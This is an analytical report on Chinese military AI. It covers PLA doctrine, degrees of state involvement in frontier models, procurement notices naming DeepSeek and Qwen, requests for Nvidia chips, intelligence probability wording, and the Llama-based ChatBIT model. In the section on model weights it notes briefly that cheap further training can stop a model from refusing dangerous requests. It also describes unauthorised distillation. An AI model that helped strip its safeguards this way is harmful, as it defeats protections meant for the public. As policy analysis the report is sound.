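# Chinese military AI and state development of frontier models: what the public evidence shows

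## China's military, its AI companies and what "state development" can mean

China has the second-strongest AI industry, after the United States, and its military intends to build its future way of fighting around AI. Officials, researchers and journalists, many of them American, have claimed that the Chinese armed forces run AI programmes out of public view, that the government steers the companies behind the best Chinese models, or that Chinese agencies have obtained models from American companies. Such claims matter even when they are wrong, because a government that believes its rival has a secret programme has a reason to start its own. This can lead to what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

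### The PLA and its plans for AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes the navy and air force, is the main part of China's armed forces. The other parts are the People's Armed Police and the militia. The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, and its military commanders share command with political commissars. Party leaders regard shared command as a strength because it secures their control, but Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) warn in *Peace Disease*, a study of PLA weaknesses for the Washington think tank CSIS, that it could slow decisions in combat. The PLA has not fought a war in decades. It is interested in AI partly because it sees software that advises commanders as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies PLA procurement notices.

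Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI supports or automates sensing, decisions and weapons. It follows two older goals, mechanization (engines, armour, aircraft) and "informatization" (sensors and networks), and China wants to speed up all three together by 2027. The PLA's core operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, gives some idea of how it would fight such a war. According to *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, the PLA wants to link its sensors and command systems in one network and use AI to sift the data, so that commanders can quickly find and exploit weak points in the American forces. The Pentagon adds that the PLA is still developing the theory and doctrine for this kind of war and was experimenting through 2024.

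Little of this requires a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time. A drone can recognise tanks using a small network trained on pictures of them. The frontier models in the claims about China are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, program and answer questions. The US Department of Defense names three military uses for them: coding for cyber operations, answering decision-makers' questions, and tailoring false or synthetic content for influence campaigns. So the ample evidence that the PLA has AI-guided drones is almost no help in judging whether it has a frontier model.

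Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian firms, universities and technology serve military needs, and vice versa. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 put himself in charge of the commission that carries it out. For AI, the Pentagon lists conferences, research funding programmes, industry associations, key state laboratories and industrial parks as the policy's channels. It says these give the PLA an "opportunity" to bring private breakthroughs into military systems. That is a weaker claim than the one people often infer from the policy, that every Chinese AI company is an arm of the military. Fusion makes cooperation easier and more likely, but establishing whether a particular company cooperates, and on what, requires evidence about that company.

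### Who trains China's models

Private or publicly traded companies train nearly all of the best-known Chinese models. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models and was also a lead investor in Moonshot AI, a startup whose models carry the name Kimi. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM series. MiniMax and StepFun began by keeping their models closed and turned to open releases after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*, a newsletter survey from the summer of 2025, placed DeepSeek and Qwen at the top of 19 laboratories, with Moonshot and Zhipu close behind. (The ranking measured what each laboratory had released to the public, not raw ability.)

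Many Chinese companies develop AI models, and the field changes quickly. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American companies that compete at the frontier with dozens of Chinese ones, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan, which in June 2026 released a large model trained entirely on Chinese chips. There is no obvious single company whose relations with the government would show whether a state programme exists, and what is true of one company may be false of another.

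Besides its AI companies, China has state-backed laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is best known for embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. Shanghai AI Laboratory has close ties to the teams behind InternLM, a family of language models, and InternVL, which also handles images. Peng Cheng Laboratory is a government-funded institute in Shenzhen. All three do research and have produced models, but in 2025 Interconnects put none of them among the frontier builders. It also noted that later versions of InternVL used Alibaba's Qwen for their language component, so in that case a state-backed laboratory was building on a company's work.

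Government help has also mattered to the companies. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, says this help played a "substantial role" in the rise of Chinese open models but was not the only cause.

These models are usually judged by their capability gap, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a given measure. The gap can differ between measures, such as those for mathematics and cyber operations. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a comparison by the research institute Epoch AI that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

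### Four degrees of state involvement

"State-developed AI" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own kind of proof.

*State use* means that a government body runs a model somebody else built, as when a military hospital downloads Qwen and has it summarise patient records. *State support* means that the government helps fund the maker, in cash or in kind. For example, a city investment fund might buy a stake in a startup or let it use a public data centre at a discount. *State direction* means that an official body sets the maker's aims, as when a ministry tells a company to put its best engineers on satellite imagery ahead of the product the company wanted to sell. *State development* means that a state body trains the model itself, with its own staff and computers, as when a state laboratory trains a language model from scratch.

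Proof of one of these is not partial proof of the next. An army can use a model whose maker has never dealt with it, so evidence of use does not establish a relationship between them. A city can hold shares in a company for the jobs and tax revenue and leave the research alone, so evidence of state money does not show who decides how it is spent. A ministry can direct a company without paying it anything, because the company needs licences.

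Direction is the hardest form of state development to establish from outside. Training a large model takes chips and electricity, investment appears in company filings, and use often appears in tenders or research papers, but an instruction may be given by phone and leave no written record. A claim of direction should name an aim that an official body set and the company then followed. Writers often infer direction instead from the party's power to give orders to any company in China. It is reasonable to assume the party has that power, but this doesn't show which orders it has given.

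### Four kinds of access to a foreign model

Reports that China "has" an American model are similarly ambiguous. They may mean only that someone in China has an account. In that case, the model stays on the company's machines, and the user sends it prompts and receives answers. The user can have the model do tasks such as writing software, but cannot inspect or change the model itself. The company can record the user's prompts, refuse some requests and close the account, so a military that relied on this access could lose it as soon as a war began.

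Somebody with an account, or with thousands of them, can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The collector sends a large set of questions to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the replies, and then adjusts the weights of a weaker model (the student) to make replies like the teacher's more probable. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. The student picks up skills that the questions draw out and may miss the rest, and companies can make distillation harder by hiding the teacher's intermediate reasoning. Distillation is also an ordinary engineering method, and DeepSeek used it to pass some of the skill of its R1 model to smaller Qwen models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Tom's Hardware reports a wide belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to this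 practice, and also that several of them deny it. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI systems for defence. If so, they had the outputs of those models but not the models themselves.

Source code consists of the programs a company uses to prepare data, train a model and serve it to customers. A competitor who obtained it could learn methods that took the company months of trial and error to find, but the code does not contain the trained model. To produce the model, the competitor would still have to assemble the data and run the training, which at the frontier takes very large numbers of advanced chips. The theft of source code is therefore a loss of know-how, perhaps a serious one, but it does not mean that anyone in China can run the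 model.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model without going through the company that made it. Further training, at a tiny fraction of the original cost, can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests or fit it to military data. The holder can also distil from it without limit, using its outputs to train other models. The obstacle is hardware, since a large model needs a rack of good chips to run at useful speed. The weights themselves are comparatively easy to move. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (roughly, the count of its weights), according to The Star's *China's top AI players* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Weights do become outdated, because they capture one model at one date and only partly reveal how its makers would build the next.

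Some companies provide this last kind of access by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run on their own machines. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish at least some open-weight models, while the American frontier companies mostly keep theirs closed. The publisher usually holds back the training data and much of the training code, so these models are not quite open source. Open weights matter to the question of state involvement because downloading them requires no contract or consent. A PLA unit can run an open Chinese or American model without its maker ever learning of it.

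### From doctrine to a fielded system

A military develops a new capability in stages, and public evidence tends to come from the early ones. The first stage is doctrine, the official texts on how the force means to fight, which can be slow to change. The PLA issued its current generation of joint doctrine in November 2020, on a trial basis, 21 years after the previous one. Next comes a tender, or request for proposal, in which a military buyer publicly states what it wants. Some tenders lead to a contract, which names a supplier and a price. The supplier then builds a prototype that works at least once, perhaps only in a favorable demonstration. The military has fielded the system only when ordinary units receive it in numbers, train with it and can repair it.

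Many of these steps fail. A tender may attract no competent bidder, or a prototype may break down outside the laboratory. The PLA's AI tenders mostly have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, from which CSET infers an emphasis on experiments and prototypes. That inference rests on the form of the notices, but it suggests that the number of tenders is a poor measure of the number of weapons.

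Public displays are difficult to place on this scale. A parade shows that a vehicle exists, but the audience cannot tell whether its software works or whether a soldier is steering it by remote control. Experts interviewed for Euronews' *AI is the key to global power status* (2026) called the true extent of China's military AI unclear, even though China has displayed autonomous drones and robot dogs. Even fielded systems may not perform well. Jones and colleagues argue that equipment does not translate directly into effectiveness, and in the PLA's case they point to corruption, which can lead to defective weapons and falsified training certificates.

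In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay on American perceptions of Chinese AI, Qian finds the same mistake in much of the Washington debate, where people confuse ambitions with achievements and resources with useful capabilities. The opposite error is also possible. Armed forces hide their best systems, so the absence of a public contract does not show that no contract exists. The sequence of steps can be used to check whether a claim is worded too strongly. A tender supports the claim that the PLA wants a system, but a stronger claim needs evidence from a later step.

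### How intelligence services word their judgements

Where public evidence gives out, much of the argument rests on the conclusions of intelligence agencies, whose everyday-looking words have fixed meanings. The American rules stand in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015); ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. An analyst who expresses a probability in words must choose from one of two parallel sets of terms:

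| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

In 2025, the US agencies judged that the PLA "likely" had plans to use large language models for disinformation, for impersonation and to support networks that carry out attacks, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In the table, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, which is weaker than many readers suppose, and the judgement is only about plans. The US Department of Defense writes that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its wargames. On the same scale, that would mean at least 95 percent, but the judgement is about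 work in progress, not a finished system.

The scale deserves some caution, because analysts do not always have it in mind when they write. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, has written and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used the scale. Analysts often write "likely" because it is the natural word.

Analytic confidence rates, as low, moderate or high, how well the sources and reasoning support a judgement. It does not measure how probable the judged event is. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. The National Intelligence University (2024) uses two invented countries to show which combinations of confidence and probability make sense. An analyst can write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, and add in a separate sentence that confidence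 in this judgement is moderate. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain and confidence low, because nobody can be 95 percent sure on poor evidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two scales. Newspapers don't have to follow this rule, and a report that an agency has "moderate confidence" in some claim about China may leave out the probability.

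Confidence is also the less standardised of the two. The directive lists what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's grasp of the topic, but it never defines the three levels. The National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released by ODNI five years later, found that all the agencies put the quality of sources first, but that only some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. It also noted an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate". Two agencies can therefore read the same reports about a Chinese laboratory, agree on the facts and still state different levels of confidence. A stated confidence level also does not protect against error. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction included confidence levels without explaining what they meant, and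 the search after the invasion found no such weapons.

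## What the Chinese military asks to buy: procurement records

Procurement notices are easier to check, at least in principle, than intelligence judgements based on sources readers cannot see, because PLA units write and publish the notices for any company that might want the work. Some are requests for products, and others are award notices, which announce who won a contract. Researchers at CSET have studied the requests and the awards separately, and other researchers have searched the notices for the names of particular AI models.

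### What PLA units asked for in 2023 and 2024

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to select the requests from a larger collection of procurement documents, and the model also translated them into English. The researchers then read a large part of the collection themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly left robots, vehicles, satellites and chips for later reports.

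The study describes where requests cluster but doesn't count them by category. Many notices are too vague to sort and others cover several tasks, so the researchers thought a count could mislead. One cluster is decision support, or software that advises commanders. Some units wanted programs that would search news, social media and business data for signs of unrest or political tension. Another unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

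Many other requests concern targeting. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps, ending with an assessment of the damage after a strike. Most of these requests concern the first three: finding the target, fixing its location and identity, and tracking it. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and PLA units asked for AI that could recognise a submarine in sonar data. They also asked for the supporting data this needs, such as salinity profiles and forecasts of underwater temperature, because salinity and temperature affect how sound travels.

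The request for an "intelligent deepfake system" is among the most detailed. The supplier was to collect public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and store them in a "fake sample library". An operator could search the library by keyword, or by describing an object or a behaviour. The system would then put faces and heads from the library onto people in existing videos, and generate whole scenes with pictures and voices. Nothing in the request requires a frontier model. Another unit wanted a module for detecting deepfakes, and specified four detection models and three sets of test data. A third unit wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

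One unit asked for an "active cyber defense" platform that would hunt for intruders on a network, lure them into honeypots (decoy systems set up to be attacked), trace where they came from, and help operators choose a response based on the intruder's past actions. Another unit wanted to use AI to stress-test encryption methods. Its notice mentioned "MISTY", probably MISTY1, a cipher that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as current ones. They may be right, but the inference rests on a few words in one notice, and someone testing the PLA's own encryption might also try old ciphers.

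Large language models appear in only some of these requests. One unit wanted a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse the people it might try to influence. Another wanted one to monitor online data for early signs of an epidemic. Many of the other requests are for ordinary military or police tools, such as a security system with over 1,000 cameras or software that checks phones for signs of gambling.

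The researchers included requests even when their purpose or use of AI was unclear. The Chinese word for "target", for example, can also mean any object that a sensor is supposed to detect, so a request for "target detection" in space may have nothing to do with shooting at satellites. The space requests were often too short for the researchers to tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, but they counted these anyway. They also counted cyber requests that mentioned collecting large amounts of data but not AI. The figure of 9,000 therefore includes an unknown number of requests that do not involve AI.

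### Who wins the contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. They counted 3,789 bidders and 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, then looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. They sorted these 338 into state-owned enterprises, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

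| Group | Organisations | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The values leave out contracts without a published price, which make up more than a third of those that went to research institutions. The number of state-owned enterprises is what remains after subtracting the other two groups from 338.)

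The organisations that won the most contracts have long-standing ties to the PLA. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and a group of seven universities with close ties to the defence industry won 114. But the nontraditional vendors together won 764, more than either of the other groups. Among them, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20 contracts, including one for a system that processes and translates speech and one for decision support. Civilian universities also won contracts. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

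McFaul and colleagues think this suggests that China may have partly succeeded in opening its defence sector to competition. Their best example is Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016 that sold a combat drone, the TB-001, to the PLA's Rocket Force. Historically, the PLA bought complete weapons only from state-owned groups. It is hard to say how far this example generalises. Newcomers can compete through public tenders, but major weapons contracts have usually gone to a state-owned supplier without competition. A collection of public notices will therefore include many newcomers even if they account for little of the PLA's total AI spending.

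"Nontraditional" is also a loose label, because it depends on what companies say about themselves. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company with a large role in state surveillance, until the parent sold its shares in 2021. iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new owners. Tengden took large investments from two provincial-level governments. McFaul and colleagues say that many of their nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

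The amounts are small. The 2,090 awards with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of China's military budget run to several hundred billion dollars a year. The average award is about $256,000, enough for some software or a server or two. The PLA published 1,039 awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent. The study gives the increase as 16 percent, which does not match its own figures. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot are not among the many winners the study profiles.

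### Requests that name a language model

Both collections end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Some of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were already for DeepSeek's models, but most published examples that name a particular model date from 2025 and 2026.

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau (2025) report finding "dozens" of documents from the previous six months on a PLA procurement platform. The documents called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The platform carries around 25,000 new notices a day, so DeepSeek appeared in fewer than one in ten thousand. That share is a poor measure of the PLA's interest, since most of what an army buys has nothing to do with AI. The bigger problem is that Cheung and Lau don't give an exact number or explain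 how they searched, so another researcher could not repeat the count.

According to Cheung and Lau, private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker in northern China with clearance for classified work. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, are all for AI hardware. A supplier like this sells the military a machine that can run DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek need not be involved in the sale because it publishes the model's weights. Cheung and Lau also interpret the awards as a sign that traditional suppliers cannot meet the demand. This is possible, but 100 Trust may have been cheaper or faster, and Cheung and Lau suggest that private firms react more quickly than state-owned ones.

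Two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describe several more requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an article written for a congressional debate on chip exports in April 2026. In August 2025, a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, drafting documents, answering questions, and analysing flight paths and images. Other units asked for DeepSeek in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, and for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province published a notice for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attack and defence. The range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

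In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. Their main concern was the use of these models by American companies, but they also examined PLA purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a report from an Indian news agency, lists five notices:

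| Date | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network, with the option of adapting them locally |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with both models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Models that run entirely on an internal network with no internet access, for writing software and building AI agents |
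| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | A local model to help write and check medical records and assist with clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

(IANS does not state the year of the May and July notices. In a news story from November 2026, dates without a year normally belong to 2026.)

The May document was a request for comments, which comes before a tender, so the PLA was still working out what to ask for. But it shows that the unit wanted four model families from four competing companies, and that all of them had to work without an outside connection. An intelligence agency or army worried about leaks would want models isolated in this way, and open weights make that possible.

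The October 2024 notice is the most likely to have involved the company that made the model. The unit could have downloaded an open version of GLM, or it could have bought a licence from Zhipu, perhaps with help adapting the model. Buying a licence would have made Zhipu a military supplier. It is unclear from IANS's account which option the unit had in mind, or whether it bought anything.

The cyber range has attracted the most attention because it suggests offensive use, but the committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. The notice of 10 July also resembles the one from Anhui in March 2025. Both are for a cyber range, name DeepSeek, and contain the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Two units may have copied the same template, or the notices may be for one project at two stages. If it is one project, adding the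 CSET examples to the House examples would count it twice, and the PLA was still looking for a cyber range sixteen months after it first advertised for one.

Some reports treated requests to buy as evidence of use. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a staff-written story on the website ChinaTechNews, opens by saying that the Chinese military is "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training. The evidence, given in the next sentence, is that the military "sought" servers able to run them. McFaul and Bresnick are more careful, but they also write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, citing requests for proposals. Near the end of their article, they say that their documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

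### Requests for Nvidia and Huawei chips

PLA units have also tried to buy the hardware that AI models run on. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026 and describe three. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which fall under American export controls. It planned to use them with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to model how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors. In July 2025, another buyer wanted a server with Nvidia H20s for a simulation system. In July 2024, a unit asked to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, roughly what 10,000 processor cores deliver in six weeks. It wanted a supplier that could also offer Nvidia's older V100 or A100 chips.

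Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. The requests are good evidence that PLA units do want these chips. They name export-controlled products in public notices, which suggests that the units expect suppliers to be able to find some. The requests don't show whether suppliers did, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale on which the PLA uses American chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also reported in 2026 that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), but this too is evidence of demand rather than acquisition.

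Other buyers want Chinese hardware, and many of the notices in CSET's collection require domestic technology. Shanxi 100 Trust builds its machines mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and it advertises their Chinese components. The two kinds of request can serve different needs. A laboratory that wants to finish a simulation this year may ask for Nvidia hardware because most AI software runs on it without changes, while a command system that has to keep working during a war with the United States needs parts that China can replace.

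In the examples that McFaul and Bresnick describe, the military orders enough chips to use an existing model but too few to train a frontier one. Sixteen H100s can run a 70-billion-parameter model and adapt it to military data, while training a frontier model from scratch takes thousands of such chips. But a buyer who wanted that many would probably not advertise for them, so the small orders are weak evidence against a larger programme elsewhere.

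### How far to trust the notices

The most obvious weakness of this evidence is that nobody has traced what the requests led to. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know whether the proposals led to workable products that the PLA adopted. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give a success rate, because the two collections do not match up. One purchase can produce several notices before the award (a statement of intent, then a tender), the PLA does not publish every award, and CSET is missing a batch of award notices from early 2023. Even an award may not lead to a working system. Winning a public contract can bring a company subsidies, prestige and access to work that the PLA never advertises, as McFaul and colleagues point out, so a firm has reason to bid for a system it is not sure it can build.

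A second problem is that none of the collections includes classified documents. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They were surprised by how openly the PLA wrote about deepfakes and offensive cyber operations, and they think it did so to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, which would not otherwise hear of the work. If they are right, the PLA advertises when it needs companies it does not already work with. It would not need to advertise for a secret frontier model, because it could assign the work to a military university or a trusted state-owned group under a classified contract.

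The numbers also depend heavily on the search. CSET first used a list of Chinese keywords to find candidate awards, then applied a second list to their titles. The second list contains very general words, including "server", "data", "analysis", "experiment" and "module". GPT-4.1-mini separately judged each notice. The researchers accepted the result when the keywords and the model agreed, and a person decided when they disagreed. The check is sensible, but the definition given to the model was also broad. It covered any hardware that "may" enable AI and any collection or processing of data, so an ordinary database server could pass both tests.

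The same search can also miss AI purchases. PLA units often leave revealing details out of titles. One university, for example, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". CSET also deliberately excluded medical systems, so it would not have counted the July 2026 notice about medical records even if the notice had appeared two years earlier. These limits don't make the studies wrong about the kinds of things the PLA wants, but a count such as 9,000 AI tenders depends as much on CSET's definition as on what the PLA issued.

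The documents are hard to check. The requests behind *China's Military AI Wish List* are no longer online, and the paper does not cite them individually because they are sensitive, though it invites readers to ask about sources. The House committees put part of their evidence in a classified annex. McFaul and Bresnick worked on all three CSET publications, so these do not independently confirm one another. McFaul and Bresnick also argue for tighter chip controls, and the committees for restrictions on Chinese models, so both had reason to pick the most alarming notices as examples.

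The PLA could plant a few procurement notices to mislead foreign analysts, but large-scale deception seems unlikely. Thousands of organisations spent time and money bidding on the contracts in CSET's collection, and most of the work is too routine to alarm anyone.

### Use, with little sign of anything more

The records are strong evidence that the PLA wants to use Chinese commercial models. Over about two years, units in different places have asked for them for office work, medicine, programming, command and cyber training. Three groups of researchers working from PLA notices have reported such requests. Some units very likely run these models now, because the weights are free and the hardware is on sale. This counts as state use, the weakest of the four degrees.

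There is less evidence of state support. When the PLA buys a server from 100 Trust and installs DeepSeek on it, the money goes to 100 Trust, not DeepSeek. iFlytek Digital and the other vendors in CSET's study earn military revenue, and a few contracts may matter a great deal to a small firm. But a typical award of a few hundred thousand dollars would be trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

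A tender gives the buyer some say over one product, since the supplier has to meet the buyer's specifications. That falls well short of state direction, and none of the published notices contains an instruction to a model developer. The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report claims that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The purchasing records do not support this claim, though the committees offer other evidence for it, including state investment and visits to Zhipu by people associated with a PLA cyber unit.

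State development of smaller AI systems for the PLA is well documented in contract award notices. The Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, won contracts to write algorithms that process sound and detect magnetic anomalies, probably for military sensors. State-owned defence groups won work on data fusion and drone simulation.

For frontier models, however, the records suggest that the military relies on commercial developers. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, China's leading commercial laboratories are developing the country's most capable models, rather than its government. Their case for chip controls depends on this, because slowing DeepSeek would do little to slow the PLA if the PLA had an equally good model of its own. The notices fit their view. The unit that wanted help with medical records would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen, which suggests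 that it may have had no special tie to either company and no better in-house model.

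## What Chinese researchers and state media publish: papers, patents and demonstrations

Procurement notices record what PLA units want. To learn what Chinese military researchers have built, or say they have built, outside analysts read their journal papers and patent applications and examine the equipment shown in state media.

### ChatBIT, a military model built on Meta's Llama

The first widely reported case was ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions. Chinese researchers built it on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. Pomfret and Pang (2024) described it in a November Reuters article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, about five months after the researchers published their paper in a Chinese journal. Some of the six researchers worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research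 body, and the others at two universities.

The ChatBIT researchers started from a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters, which was small even then. Pomfret and Pang identify it as Llama 2. Cheung (2024), in the Jamestown Foundation article *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also calls it Llama 2 but cites Meta's early 2023 paper on the first Llama. Either way, the base model was about a year old or older when the ChatBIT paper came out. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Cheung cites their paper when explaining LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less computing power because it trains only small matrices added to the model's layers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

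The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, for example, and Vicuna did not. ChatBIT also scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Training on military dialogues would bring a model's wording closer to the reference and raise these scores, whether or not its answers became more accurate. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung traces that number to a March 2023 test of Vicuna, so it does not measure how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4.

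Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its rules against military use. Meta could do little to enforce those rules because anyone can download the weights. A spokesperson also called the role of one outdated Llama model irrelevant, given how much China was already spending on AI. Meta had an interest in playing the story down, but Fortune (2024) was also sceptical and pointed out that nobody knew whether the Chinese military was using ChatBIT at all. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence contractors. The change covered uses in cybersecurity and intelligence, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore.

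Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of words) that most models learn from. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions of tokens go into a model's original training, which Meta had already done, and fine-tuning normally takes far less data. A hundred thousand examples can teach a model military vocabulary and a style of answering, but they are unlikely to give a 13-billion-parameter model good judgement about war. The researchers listed strategic planning and command decisions as uses to explore in the future.

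ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation of electronic warfare. Llama chose the general settings for jamming an enemy radar, and a second program, trained by trial and error, made moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the reward score, the simulation's measure of success, by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at an institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, explored using Llama 2 to make computer-controlled forces behave more realistically in training exercises.

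ChatBIT falls somewhere between state use and state development of a model. A military institute trained the final model, but nearly all of the model's general ability came from Meta's Llama. ChatBIT is good evidence that in 2024 the AMS had people who could adapt an open model, as many university groups around the world could, but not that they could have made Llama.

### Patents for military intelligence work

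The cybersecurity company Recorded Future looked at a wider range of documents. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, collected PLA newspaper articles, academic papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity, mostly from 2023 onward, to find out how the PLA wants to use generative AI for intelligence. The patents are the most specific part of her evidence:

| Filed | Applicant | Proposed use | Models named |
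|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AMS War Research Institute | Turning online news into datasets of political and economic events | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| September 2024 | AMS Systems Engineering Institute | Summarising public information | GPT-4, Llama, Claude, Gopher, ChatGLM, Qwen-VL and others |
| September 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Extracting events from text | none listed by Haver |
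| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite images | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B |
| October 2024 | Norinco research institute | Supporting every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM |
| December 2024 | AMS Military Science Information Research Center | Writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan |

(Haver's summary dates the Norinco application to December, but her detailed account gives October.)

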